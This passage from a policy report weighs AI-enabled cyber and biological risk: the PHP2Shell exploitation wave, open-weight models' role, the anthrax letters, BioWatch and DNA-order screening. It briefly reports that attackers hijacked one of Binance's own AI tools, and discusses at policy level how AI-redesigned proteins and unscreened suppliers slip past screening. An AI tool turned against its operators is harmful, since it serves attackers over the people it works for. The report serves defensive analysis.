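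*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the post. Either details of the flaws had leaked by then or someone else had found them. The second explanation is quite possible, since two teams had already found both flaws. In either case, defenders had no adaptation buffer for these flaws.

Cloudflare's chief executive said its network received thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and hundreds of thousands within two hours (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed by the 22nd. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

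### Why most attempts failed

A working attack on PHP turned out to be hard to build because modern systems shuffle where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attacker cannot easily predict where to strike. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that on 23 October researchers demonstrated a way around this protection, though nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in. Like the frozen templates in Firefox, memory shuffling was a general protection that existed long before anyone knew about these flaws.

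Sanabria, a security practitioner who followed the episode, thought that none of the public attack code worked. "We lucked out SO FAR", he wrote, adding that public code is a poor guide to what criminals hold privately. Calif and the security company Trail of Bits had working attacks but kept them private. The head of Trail of Bits said its version worked reliably on servers with ordinary settings. A researcher at another firm had built an attack in less than a day.

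The millions of attempts are therefore a poor measure of danger. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they are independent, and a million runs of the same broken program are not independent. The danger would rise suddenly if someone published an attack that worked on most servers, however many earlier attempts had failed.

The same episode shows that hardening can protect systems well and still deter almost no attacks. Each attempt had a tiny chance of success, but attempts multiplied after the fixes came out, because each one took almost no effort and the sender had little to fear. By 26 October one Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Some attempts came from operators of Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices such as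 home routers and cameras, so an address may lead only to another victim.

### How far the fixes spread

There is little evidence on how quickly owners installed the fixes. The Hacker News cites a count from the day before the release, when about 884,000 servers, 59% of those that reported a PHP version, reported 8.1 or older. PHP no longer supported those versions, and The Hacker News expected their owners to get no fix. But PHP's emergency release covered some of them, back to version 7.4, according to the security feed OffSeq.

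OffSeq's later summary still counted "millions" of servers as vulnerable. That figure is hard to check because only about 2.2 million servers in the earlier count disclosed that they ran PHP, and many others do not. Sanabria adds that PHP runs inside routers, storage boxes and company appliances, some of them more than ten years old. Their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to fix them, as hospitals with old MRI scanners did in 2017. Sanabria considered these devices a low risk so long as they were not open to the internet.

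Some organisations, including Japanese banks and airlines, took services offline rather than wait. Silcock lists Wikimedia, the art site DeviantArt and much of the British government among those affected. Shutting down a site is an effective defence against a flaw in its server, but users lose the service just as they would if an attacker had disabled it. Similarly, 46 English hospital trusts suffered disruption in 2017 without being infected.

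PHP warned on 23 October of a further flaw that affected only unusual configurations. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that PHP advised owners to switch off the feature involved until the next routine release. Defenders who can disable a feature they don't need can protect themselves before a fix exists.

### Confirmed intrusions and their suspects

The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had deliberately set up the servers to be easy targets, and he recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained control of one. This proved that attackers had code that could take over a server, but not that it worked on a typical website.

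Investigators struggled to establish even how an intruder had got in. On 23 October, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm that the intruder had used either flaw.

Corvin (2026) reported a more serious case on 28 October in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls, and reached a network connected with the US government. OffSeq lists compromises of Palo Alto Networks devices, which may be the same intrusions. The attribution came within about a week of the fixes, but "linked to China" is looser than a government's formal accusation, and nothing suggests that the attribution led to a penalty.

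*Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw in GitLab, software that teams use to store and build their code. The flaw had the highest possible severity rating and let an attacker run code on a GitLab server without logging in. Hackers used it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system that many companies build their own software on. Arghire's summary does not name a group. An intruder on such a server may be able to tamper with code that others will install, which is how NotPetya reached its victims through M.E.Doc, but Arghire does not report that this happened here.

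The month's largest reported loss had a different cause. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that no other step needed AI.

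### Which cases involved an open-weight model

News coverage of the October emergencies often did not distinguish between flaws that defenders had found, flaws that attackers had used, and flaws that someone had found with an open-weight model. Few flaws belong to more than one of these groups.

| Case | How it came to light | Known use by attackers | Link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
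| PHP2Shell | Calif and Wiz, with closed models | Yes | None established |
| GitLab flaw | Public by 23 October | Yes, against Alpine Linux | None established |
| Second Firefox flaw | Epoch AI's test | None known | Yes, GLM-5.3 |
| More than 2,400 flaws on Z.AI's site | Z.AI's own scans | Not known | Yes, by Z.AI's account |

The clearest links to open-weight models are on the defenders' side. Z.AI says that its models have found more than 1,000 serious flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run. Its models evidently find real flaws, but the count may be too high. Z.AI has an interest in reporting a large number, and Project Glasswing's reviewers rejected or downgraded many of the flaws that Anthropic's model had rated serious.

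Nobody has publicly shown that a criminal or a government used GLM-5.3 to find or exploit any of October's flaws. Blanco noted on 7 October that, more than a month after the release, nobody had attributed a serious attack to the model. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, in which researchers found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But the attack came before Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

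The lack of known cases since August in which attackers used a privately run open model is only weak evidence that there were none, because a victim sees the traffic that reaches its servers but not the model that produced it. When Hugging Face investigated its own breach in July, it could not tell whether the intruder had used a closed or an open model until OpenAI came forward. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that attackers used a privately run open model in ten serious intrusions, and that investigators could prove it in 5% of such cases. There would still be about a 60% chance that none of the ten came to light. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that attackers had or had not used the model in this way should, after hearing of no cases, be only about 63% sure that they had not.

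### Was the world "more or less fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the boldest claim that open release had done little harm. In early October he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change. He also called the opposing view a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail.

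In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October after the PHP and GitLab emergencies, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier post but admits to being nervous about it. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He gives more credit to people who had reasonably predicted a period of instability, but still thinks others exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The revision is smaller than it may look, since Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had already conceded that attacks on computer infrastructure were a far more tangible risk than the dangers people had previously feared from open models.

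Events up to December fit Lambert's description of an acceleration better than Wiblin's disaster. No flaw that autumn, including PHP2Shell, produced a worm like WannaCry, and the known intrusions were limited and targeted. Lambert points out that the chaos has so far been confined to the people who run large digital products, who have had to work very hard. He regards the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

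His claim about April is weaker, because defenders had time to repair flaws before GLM-5.3 was released. Between April and August, Mozilla and the other Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to repair a large number of flaws, and other companies had closed models to search for flaws with. If Anthropic had published its model in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as those defenders, before Mozilla issued the 271 repairs in Firefox 150. The mild outcome came after a delay of nearly five months, so it cannot show that the delay was unnecessary. The delay deserves less credit, however, because open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of flaws.

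His prediction is also harder to falsify than he suggests. Researchers can measure whether attacks do more damage than before, but if the damage has increased, they will struggle to show how much of the increase came from open models rather than closed ones, stolen accounts or hackers working without AI.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe had made the broader argument for wide access on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 existed. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe argued that skilled attackers could already get into nearly any organisation, so they gain less from a new tool than defenders who are currently losing. He added that AI capable of writing convincing scam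 messages had been available for years without transforming crime, and that restriction would fail anyway because open-weight models were only months behind.

Saxe's main recommendation was to make closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He reasoned that attackers would avoid monitored tools, leaving defenders with the better ones. He also wanted American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, largely because he feared that businesses would otherwise come to run their servers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese government. He accepted that open release gives attackers "more capability in the shadows".

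Saxe had described that capability in another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which warned that criminals who ran such a model privately could each direct a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. The two posts are compatible, because a tool can help criminals a great deal and still help defenders more, but this one makes it harder to dismiss the size of the benefit to criminals.

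The October emergencies support part of his case. Defenders with the best models found the PHP flaws and had fixes ready within days of the first attempts. But those models were closed, so the episode is evidence for wide access to closed models, not for publishing weights. The strongest example of an open model helping a defender is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs.

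Saxe's argument is weaker where it treats defenders as a single group. Large companies own most of the computing power he counts on, and that power doesn't update a small firm's forgotten web server. He recognises the problem and wants the industry to clear away outdated software, exposed administration pages and excessive user privileges. That work was already overdue when WannaCry spread. Whether access favours defence depends on whether organisations do this work, which becomes more urgent as models get better at finding flaws.

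### Whether October confirmed the warnings

Others thought the warnings had come true. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by predicting that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that the models Anthropic had expected to spread "have now arrived", and that Z.AI's lax safeguards had significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Many saw the wave of disclosures three weeks later as the result.

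The tests confirm the warnings about the model's ability. An anonymous user can now download a model that turns a published fix into a working attack, and the Firefox work showed how much this costs. The warnings about harm remain unproven. AI did contribute to the emergencies, by finding PHP's flaws and probably by helping attackers study them, but the only models anyone has linked to the flaws' discovery are closed. A ban on open weights would not have stopped Calif and Wiz from finding the flaws or kept the secret from leaking.

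*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between these camps. It accepts that criminals will use open models to hack people and may do billions of dollars of damage. But it argues that this damage would be visible while society could still respond, unlike a takeover by a superintelligent AI that conceals its intentions until it is ready. On this view, governments can wait for evidence before restricting open models because of crime.

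The argument must account for the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more while harm may occur. The dilemma is harder for models with published weights because the damage may be visible even if its cause is unclear. Waiting is easiest to justify if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and defenders can repair the harm between releases.

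The interval between models is short. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into attacks. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model anyone could download, and Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best closed models on general ability. By then defenders had faced GLM-5.3 for a little over three months, and attackers already had a stronger model.

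## Biological attack: the 2001 anthrax letters and the screening of DNA orders

Mozilla can send its users a repaired browser within days, but defending people against a disease takes drugs, vaccines, masks and cleaner air, which somebody has to make, pay for and deliver. The attacker may also be harder to find, because the victims may not know there was an attack. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately infected 751 people with salmonella. Health officials blamed careless food handling until the commune's leader accused some of his followers a year later.

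### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven had the skin form. The other eleven had inhaled spores, and five of them died.

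Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and effective antibiotics already existed. Health officials did not need to know who had sent the letters to offer these drugs to about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores. None of those people fell ill, but fewer than half finished the 60-day course, so the drugs probably explain only part of that result.

Finding the sender took almost seven years. Seventeen FBI agents and ten postal inspectors spent 600,000 hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents and drew on 29 laboratories. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million, and then cleared him. By that time the FBI suspected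 Bruce Ivins, another Fort Detrick scientist. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. In February 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case.

When technicians grew bacteria from the letters, some colonies looked unusual because they carried mutations. The FBI's scientists developed tests for four of these mutations and ran them on samples of the same strain, known as Ames, from laboratories around the world. The results, which were the main scientific evidence, pointed to a flask of spores at Fort Detrick.

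The National Research Council agreed that the spores were the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered them. It found that the match with the flask was consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another laboratory's culture, and the FBI had not explored this possibility rigorously. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too loose to ensure comparable samples. The spores had not come straight from the flask, so somebody must have grown more. The committee could not tell how much skill the sender had needed, so the scientific evidence did little to narrow the list of people who could have done it.

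The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on a traditional investigation, which the committee had no mandate to judge. Ivins may well have been guilty, but the FBI publicly accused the wrong man first and took most of a decade to settle on Ivins. This happened even though the FBI had unusually good leads, since relatively few laboratories held the Ames strain.

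### Treated mail, stockpiles and air sensors

Meanwhile the United States invested in denial and resilience. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimate that the federal government spent nearly $80 billion on civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, mostly on programmes that also served ordinary public health.

The Postal Service began irradiating mail for federal offices in Washington and installed sensors in its sorting centres. A sorting centre is a choke point, a step that every attacker who uses the mail must pass through and where a defender can check everyone. The sensors test a letter the same way whoever posted it, but they cannot detect spores that arrive by another route.

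Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines that have no commercial market. Its first large contract, worth $877 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine, and the government cancelled it in 2006 after the manufacturer missed a deadline. The national stockpile eventually held enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Such purchases reduce B, the attacker's benefit, in a smallpox or anthrax attack. They do little against a disease nobody planned for. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile held about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

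The air sensors had the weakest record. BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2003, draws air through filters in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and laboratories test the filters for the genetic material of a few dangerous agents. According to The Hill's *Feds’ bioterror detection system can’t be trusted, watchdog warns*, lawmakers feared that the program had cost more than $1 billion without proving that it could detect an attack. Through 2014 it had raised 149 alarms, none caused by an attack.

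The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Biosurveillance* (2015) that the Department of Homeland Security had no reliable information on whether BioWatch could detect an attack. Officials said that it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But they had never specified how small a release the sensors must catch, or how often, so no test could show whether the system was good enough. The computer models they cited did not use the sensors' test results. Testers cannot release live anthrax in a city, so they had tested the sensors in chambers or with harmless substitutes.

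Getting a result could take up to 36 hours because staff have to collect the filters by hand. American cities plan to give antibiotics to their whole population within 48 hours of deciding to do so. Together these steps could take up to three and a half days, which would still be soon enough to save many people exposed to anthrax if the sensors worked. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't claim it works" (*U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015). The department called the programme "a critical part of our nation's defense", WGCU (2015) reported.

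Attempts to replace BioWatch have gone badly. The department cancelled a faster version in April 2014 and another upgrade in 2018. In 2021 it was working on sensors that detect unusual particles in the air, but pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can set them off, as HSToday reported. GAO's main recommendation was that the department first establish what the existing system could do, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented. A detector of unknown quality might still deter an attacker who believes it works, although a published audit makes that harder to believe.

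### Checking orders for DNA

A more promising place to stop an attack is earlier in the process, when the DNA is ordered. A researcher can send a gene's sequence, a string of letters, to a company that makes the DNA and mails it back. In 2002 scientists in New York made poliovirus from its published sequence, using commercially supplied DNA and no live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's response. After the anthrax letters, an early DNA company called Blue Heron agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members now account for an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

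Its members screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with a database of pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. It can then refuse the order, ask for more information or report it to the authorities.

The sequence check works the same way for a criminal, a foreign agent and a careless student, and it makes no difference whether a closed AI model, a stolen one or an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards helped with the design. A design is only text until somebody makes the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers regard this step as the key place to intercept misuse, even as AI advances affect almost every other stage of weapons development. Like hardening victims,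 screening protects against models already in circulation, but it needs the cooperation of hundreds of suppliers instead of millions of potential victims.

Screening DNA orders applies only to pathogens built from ordered DNA. It would not have stopped the anthrax letters, whose spores descended from bacteria that scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

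### How much gets through

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped choose the fragment to be as harmless as possible. A team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the best-known test since then, with the FBI's approval. The team placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of them shipped it. The buyer had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, so the customer checks had failed as well as the sequence checks.

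The orders dated from October 2023, and the team published its results in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped, so membership was little guarantee that a supplier would refuse an order. No company had broken the law. Esvelt told the senators that thousands of skilled people could now make infectious viruses from DNA that companies sell. Other specialists are less alarmed. Epstein and colleagues note that some regard an order as only the first step in a complicated process, and point out that an attacker could obtain pathogens in other ways. The test measured how often suppliers shipped, not how often an attack would succeed.

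AI created a further problem because it can be used to redesign harmful proteins, and software that looks for known sequences may miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and several partners published a test of this in *Science*. They used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 digital variants, then ran these through four screening programs, some of which missed many of them. After the researchers and the programs' makers worked on a fix, the updated programs flagged an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep working. The team made none of the proteins, so the test does not show how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous. The researchers also withheld some data and left an independent body to decide who may see it.

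The fix resembles a software patch but is much easier to install, because a few companies write the screening programs and an update reaches every supplier that uses one of them. With PHP2Shell, by contrast, the owners of an enormous number of web servers each had to act. But attackers adapt too. Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests the updated programs still varied in quality and missed some AI-redesigned sequences.

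Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, acknowledge the same weakness. Their concession is more significant because they work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long campaigned for screening. They think new laboratory techniques mean current screening is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may have left many screening procedures inadequate until someone updates them. They think improved methods can close the gaps, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working.

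Screening updates do not help at suppliers that do not screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This fits with the estimate that consortium members make 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, because the members include the largest companies and some smaller companies may screen without advertising it. Most legitimate orders therefore probably pass through a check, but a buyer who wanted to avoid one would have many other suppliers to choose from.

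Some suppliers skip screening mostly because of money. Screening takes staff time and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. The public gets nearly all of the benefit of screening. The hospital manager faced the same problem in 2017, but DNA suppliers also compete with one another, so a conscientious one can lose customers.

### The law in late 2026

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
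|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published |

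None of the three yet requires every seller to screen orders. The EU's proposal would go furthest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, as Mehta and Hopkins report. New Zealand considered a similar law, but it stalled over unrelated rules on genetic modification. China has no national rules, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium and say they screen.

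The Biden administration had planned to require federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May President Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. It came 15 months after that deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit.

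The new version is stricter. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify their screening programs and try to get past them. Approved suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

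The policy applies only to people who receive federal money, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without it, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover DNA printers already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would find it simplest to screen everyone.

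American rules on screening DNA orders may affect foreign suppliers, because the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers will want American customers. But NTI notes that a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost of screening.

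Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to all suppliers. Senator Cotton's office lists several large DNA companies among supporters of the Senate version. Their support makes sense, because a rule that binds every supplier would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. A June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, also argues that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". Traceability here comes from the records, which investigators could search after an attack. The FBI had no such records in 2001. In the attacker's inequality, screening lowers the chance of success, p, and record-keeping raises the chance of identification, q.

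### Metal detectors and displacement

Hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. In January 1973 the United States began screening every airline passenger with metal detectors and searching hand luggage, and only a handful of hijackings followed each year. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, when 11 took place, if the government had not introduced screening and the authorities had not begun to catch more hijackers. He estimated that screening cost between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking it deterred.

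In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked for side effects of these policies. Using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how different kinds of attack normally rose and fell together and tested whether the pattern changed when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassies fell and assassinations rose. The method cannot show that the same people switched from one kind of attack to another, but the timing and the similarity of the crimes make displacement the most likely explanation.

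Enders and Sandler also tested a punishment, the American bombing of Libya in April 1986 in retaliation for a terrorist bombing in Berlin. Attacks on American and British targets rose soon afterwards and then fell, and the raid had no lasting effect on their number. The metal detectors worked better against terrorists than the raid did, even after allowing for displacement.

How much displacement matters depends on where the attackers go. Suppose that a defence stops one kind of attack, that a share *d* of the attackers switch to another, and that the new attack does *s* times as much harm. The share of harm prevented is then

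**1 − d·s**

If 80% of would-be biological attackers turn to an attack one-thousandth as deadly, such as a shooting, screening still prevents 99.9% of the harm. If the same 80% find a supplier that does not screen, the harm of each attack is unchanged (s = 1) and screening prevents only 20%. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that closing the routes to the same weapon should come first. Unscreened suppliers are one such route, and American state laws may create others. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

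Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 take account of this. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want rules and disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. The earlier invented figures for an attacker the victim will probably not identify show why this uncertainty matters. If 80% of suppliers screened and caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time.

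| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net result for attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 72% of orders stopped, no follow-up | 17 | 20 | −3 |
| 72% stopped, police trace 60% of those buyers | 17 | 56 | −39 |
| Attacker knows a supplier that does not screen | 60 | 20 | +40 |

Following up a refused order raises the attacker's cost more than the refusal does. It also makes repeated attempts riskier. Intruders in a computer network lose almost nothing by trying again, but somebody who places two orders under these assumptions has a 92% chance of alerting at least one supplier. The last row shows that the benefit quickly disappears if the buyer can tell which suppliers do not check orders.

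Deterrence would be weaker against someone who badly wants mass casualties. If B is 400 instead of 100, the expected gain in the third row rises to 67, which exceeds the cost of 56, so the attacker goes ahead. Screening would still stop 72% of such attempts.

Airport screening failed in another way on 11 September 2001, when the hijackers carried short knives that the rules then allowed on board. A check at a choke point finds only what its designers thought to look for, and proteins redesigned by AI challenge DNA screening through the same weakness.

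### Delay, detect and defend

Esvelt treats screening as one part of a larger plan. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he assumes that many people will gain the ability to cause a pandemic, and that some of them will remain unidentified until it is too late. He therefore argues that governments should delay the spread of that ability, detect any outbreak early, and be able to stop infections without waiting for a vaccine.

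**Delay.** Besides universal screening, Esvelt proposed an international ban on experiments that identify which viruses could cause pandemics, and liability for laboratories whose work goes catastrophically wrong. In his Senate testimony he asked for an independent board that would decide, among other things, when publishing a genome would irreparably harm national security. Federal researchers published the 1918 virus's sequence in 2005, and nobody can withdraw it now, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Publishing genomes also helps vaccine designers, so the board would sometimes slow defenders down.

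**Detect.** BioWatch looks for a few listed agents. Esvelt wants laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage and travellers and look for anything growing exponentially, which would catch a virus that was not on the list. In 2026 some airports and sewage works were running pilot projects of this kind, but these fell well short of a national warning system.

The value of greater sensitivity follows from how epidemics grow. If infections double every *D* days, a system that can spot a virus at a tenth of the prevalence raises the alarm earlier by

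**D × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × D days**

This gives ten more days of warning if infections double every three days, and 23 if they double every week. Ten days is enough time to hand out masks from a warehouse but not to build a mask factory.

Esvelt's defence aims to keep food, water, power, hospitals and the police running while the outbreak is brought under control, so essential workers need protective equipment that reliably works. Suitable reusable respirators are already on sale. As an illustration, buying a $40 respirator for each of 50 million workers would cost $2 billion, well under half of what Congress set aside for Project BioShield. A respirator also works against any airborne germ, unlike a vaccine, which works against one.

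Cleaner indoor air also protects people against any airborne germ, even if they don't know there is an outbreak. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published a voluntary standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings. Esvelt's paper favours far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be safe for people in the room. In 2022, British researchers used it to remove about 98% of airborne bacteria from a room-sized test chamber. However, a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at most a modest fall in respiratory infections, perhaps because residents also caught them in rooms without the units.

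Vaccines would be the last defence to arrive, even if developed quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete its trials received authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's sequence, a record by a wide margin. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days. In 100 days, 100 cases become about two million if infections double weekly, but only about 1,000 if masks, cleaner air and caution stretch the doubling time to 30 days. A quick vaccine is therefore much more useful if other measures have already slowed the epidemic. Vaccine development suffered a setback in August 2025, when the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

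| Measure | State in late 2026 | Rough time to wide coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | Partial rules in the US, voluntary in the UK | One to four years |
| Sequencing of sewage and travellers | Pilot projects | Several years |
| Respirators for essential workers | On sale, few stockpiled for this purpose | One to three years |
| Cleaner indoor air | Voluntary standards, few buildings | A decade or more |
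| Vaccine against a new virus | 326 days achieved, 100 days the goal | Starts only after the virus appears |

The times in the last column are estimates. Apart from the vaccine record, they depend mainly on money and political will. Gronvall supports screening and also wants more money and political will for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because these help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

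### Months in software, years in biology

Project Glasswing's adaptation buffer lasted months, long enough for determined software owners to fix nearly everything. If building owners improved the air in 5% of their buildings each year, they would cover 2% to 3% of them in four to seven months. A biological buffer of that length would end before most of the measures in the table began to work, so governments have to start before they see the dangerous capability.

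Starting late also does far more harm in an epidemic than in a cyberattack, because victims multiply until somebody slows the spread, while each week of repairs leaves fewer vulnerable machines.

Defenders do have some advantages in biology. An attacker needs materials, skill and laboratory time as well as a design, which keeps C, the cost of an attack, much higher than in computing, and somebody might notice any of the physical steps. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on other such steps, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. A contagious pathogen would also threaten the attacker's own country, which is the kind of entanglement that Joseph Nye describes. That ought to deter most governments even if nobody could identify them, but it would not deter a group that wants a catastrophe for its own sake.

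AI may erode the advantage. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observed that AI developers and the American and British government institutes that test their models now treat a major biological attack with AI's help as a credible concern. Esvelt estimated in 2024 that thousands of people already had the necessary skill, and Mehta and Hopkins expect automated laboratories and AI agents to compound the risk. It is uncertain how fast that will happen, and the defences are short of people as well as money. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines that print DNA.
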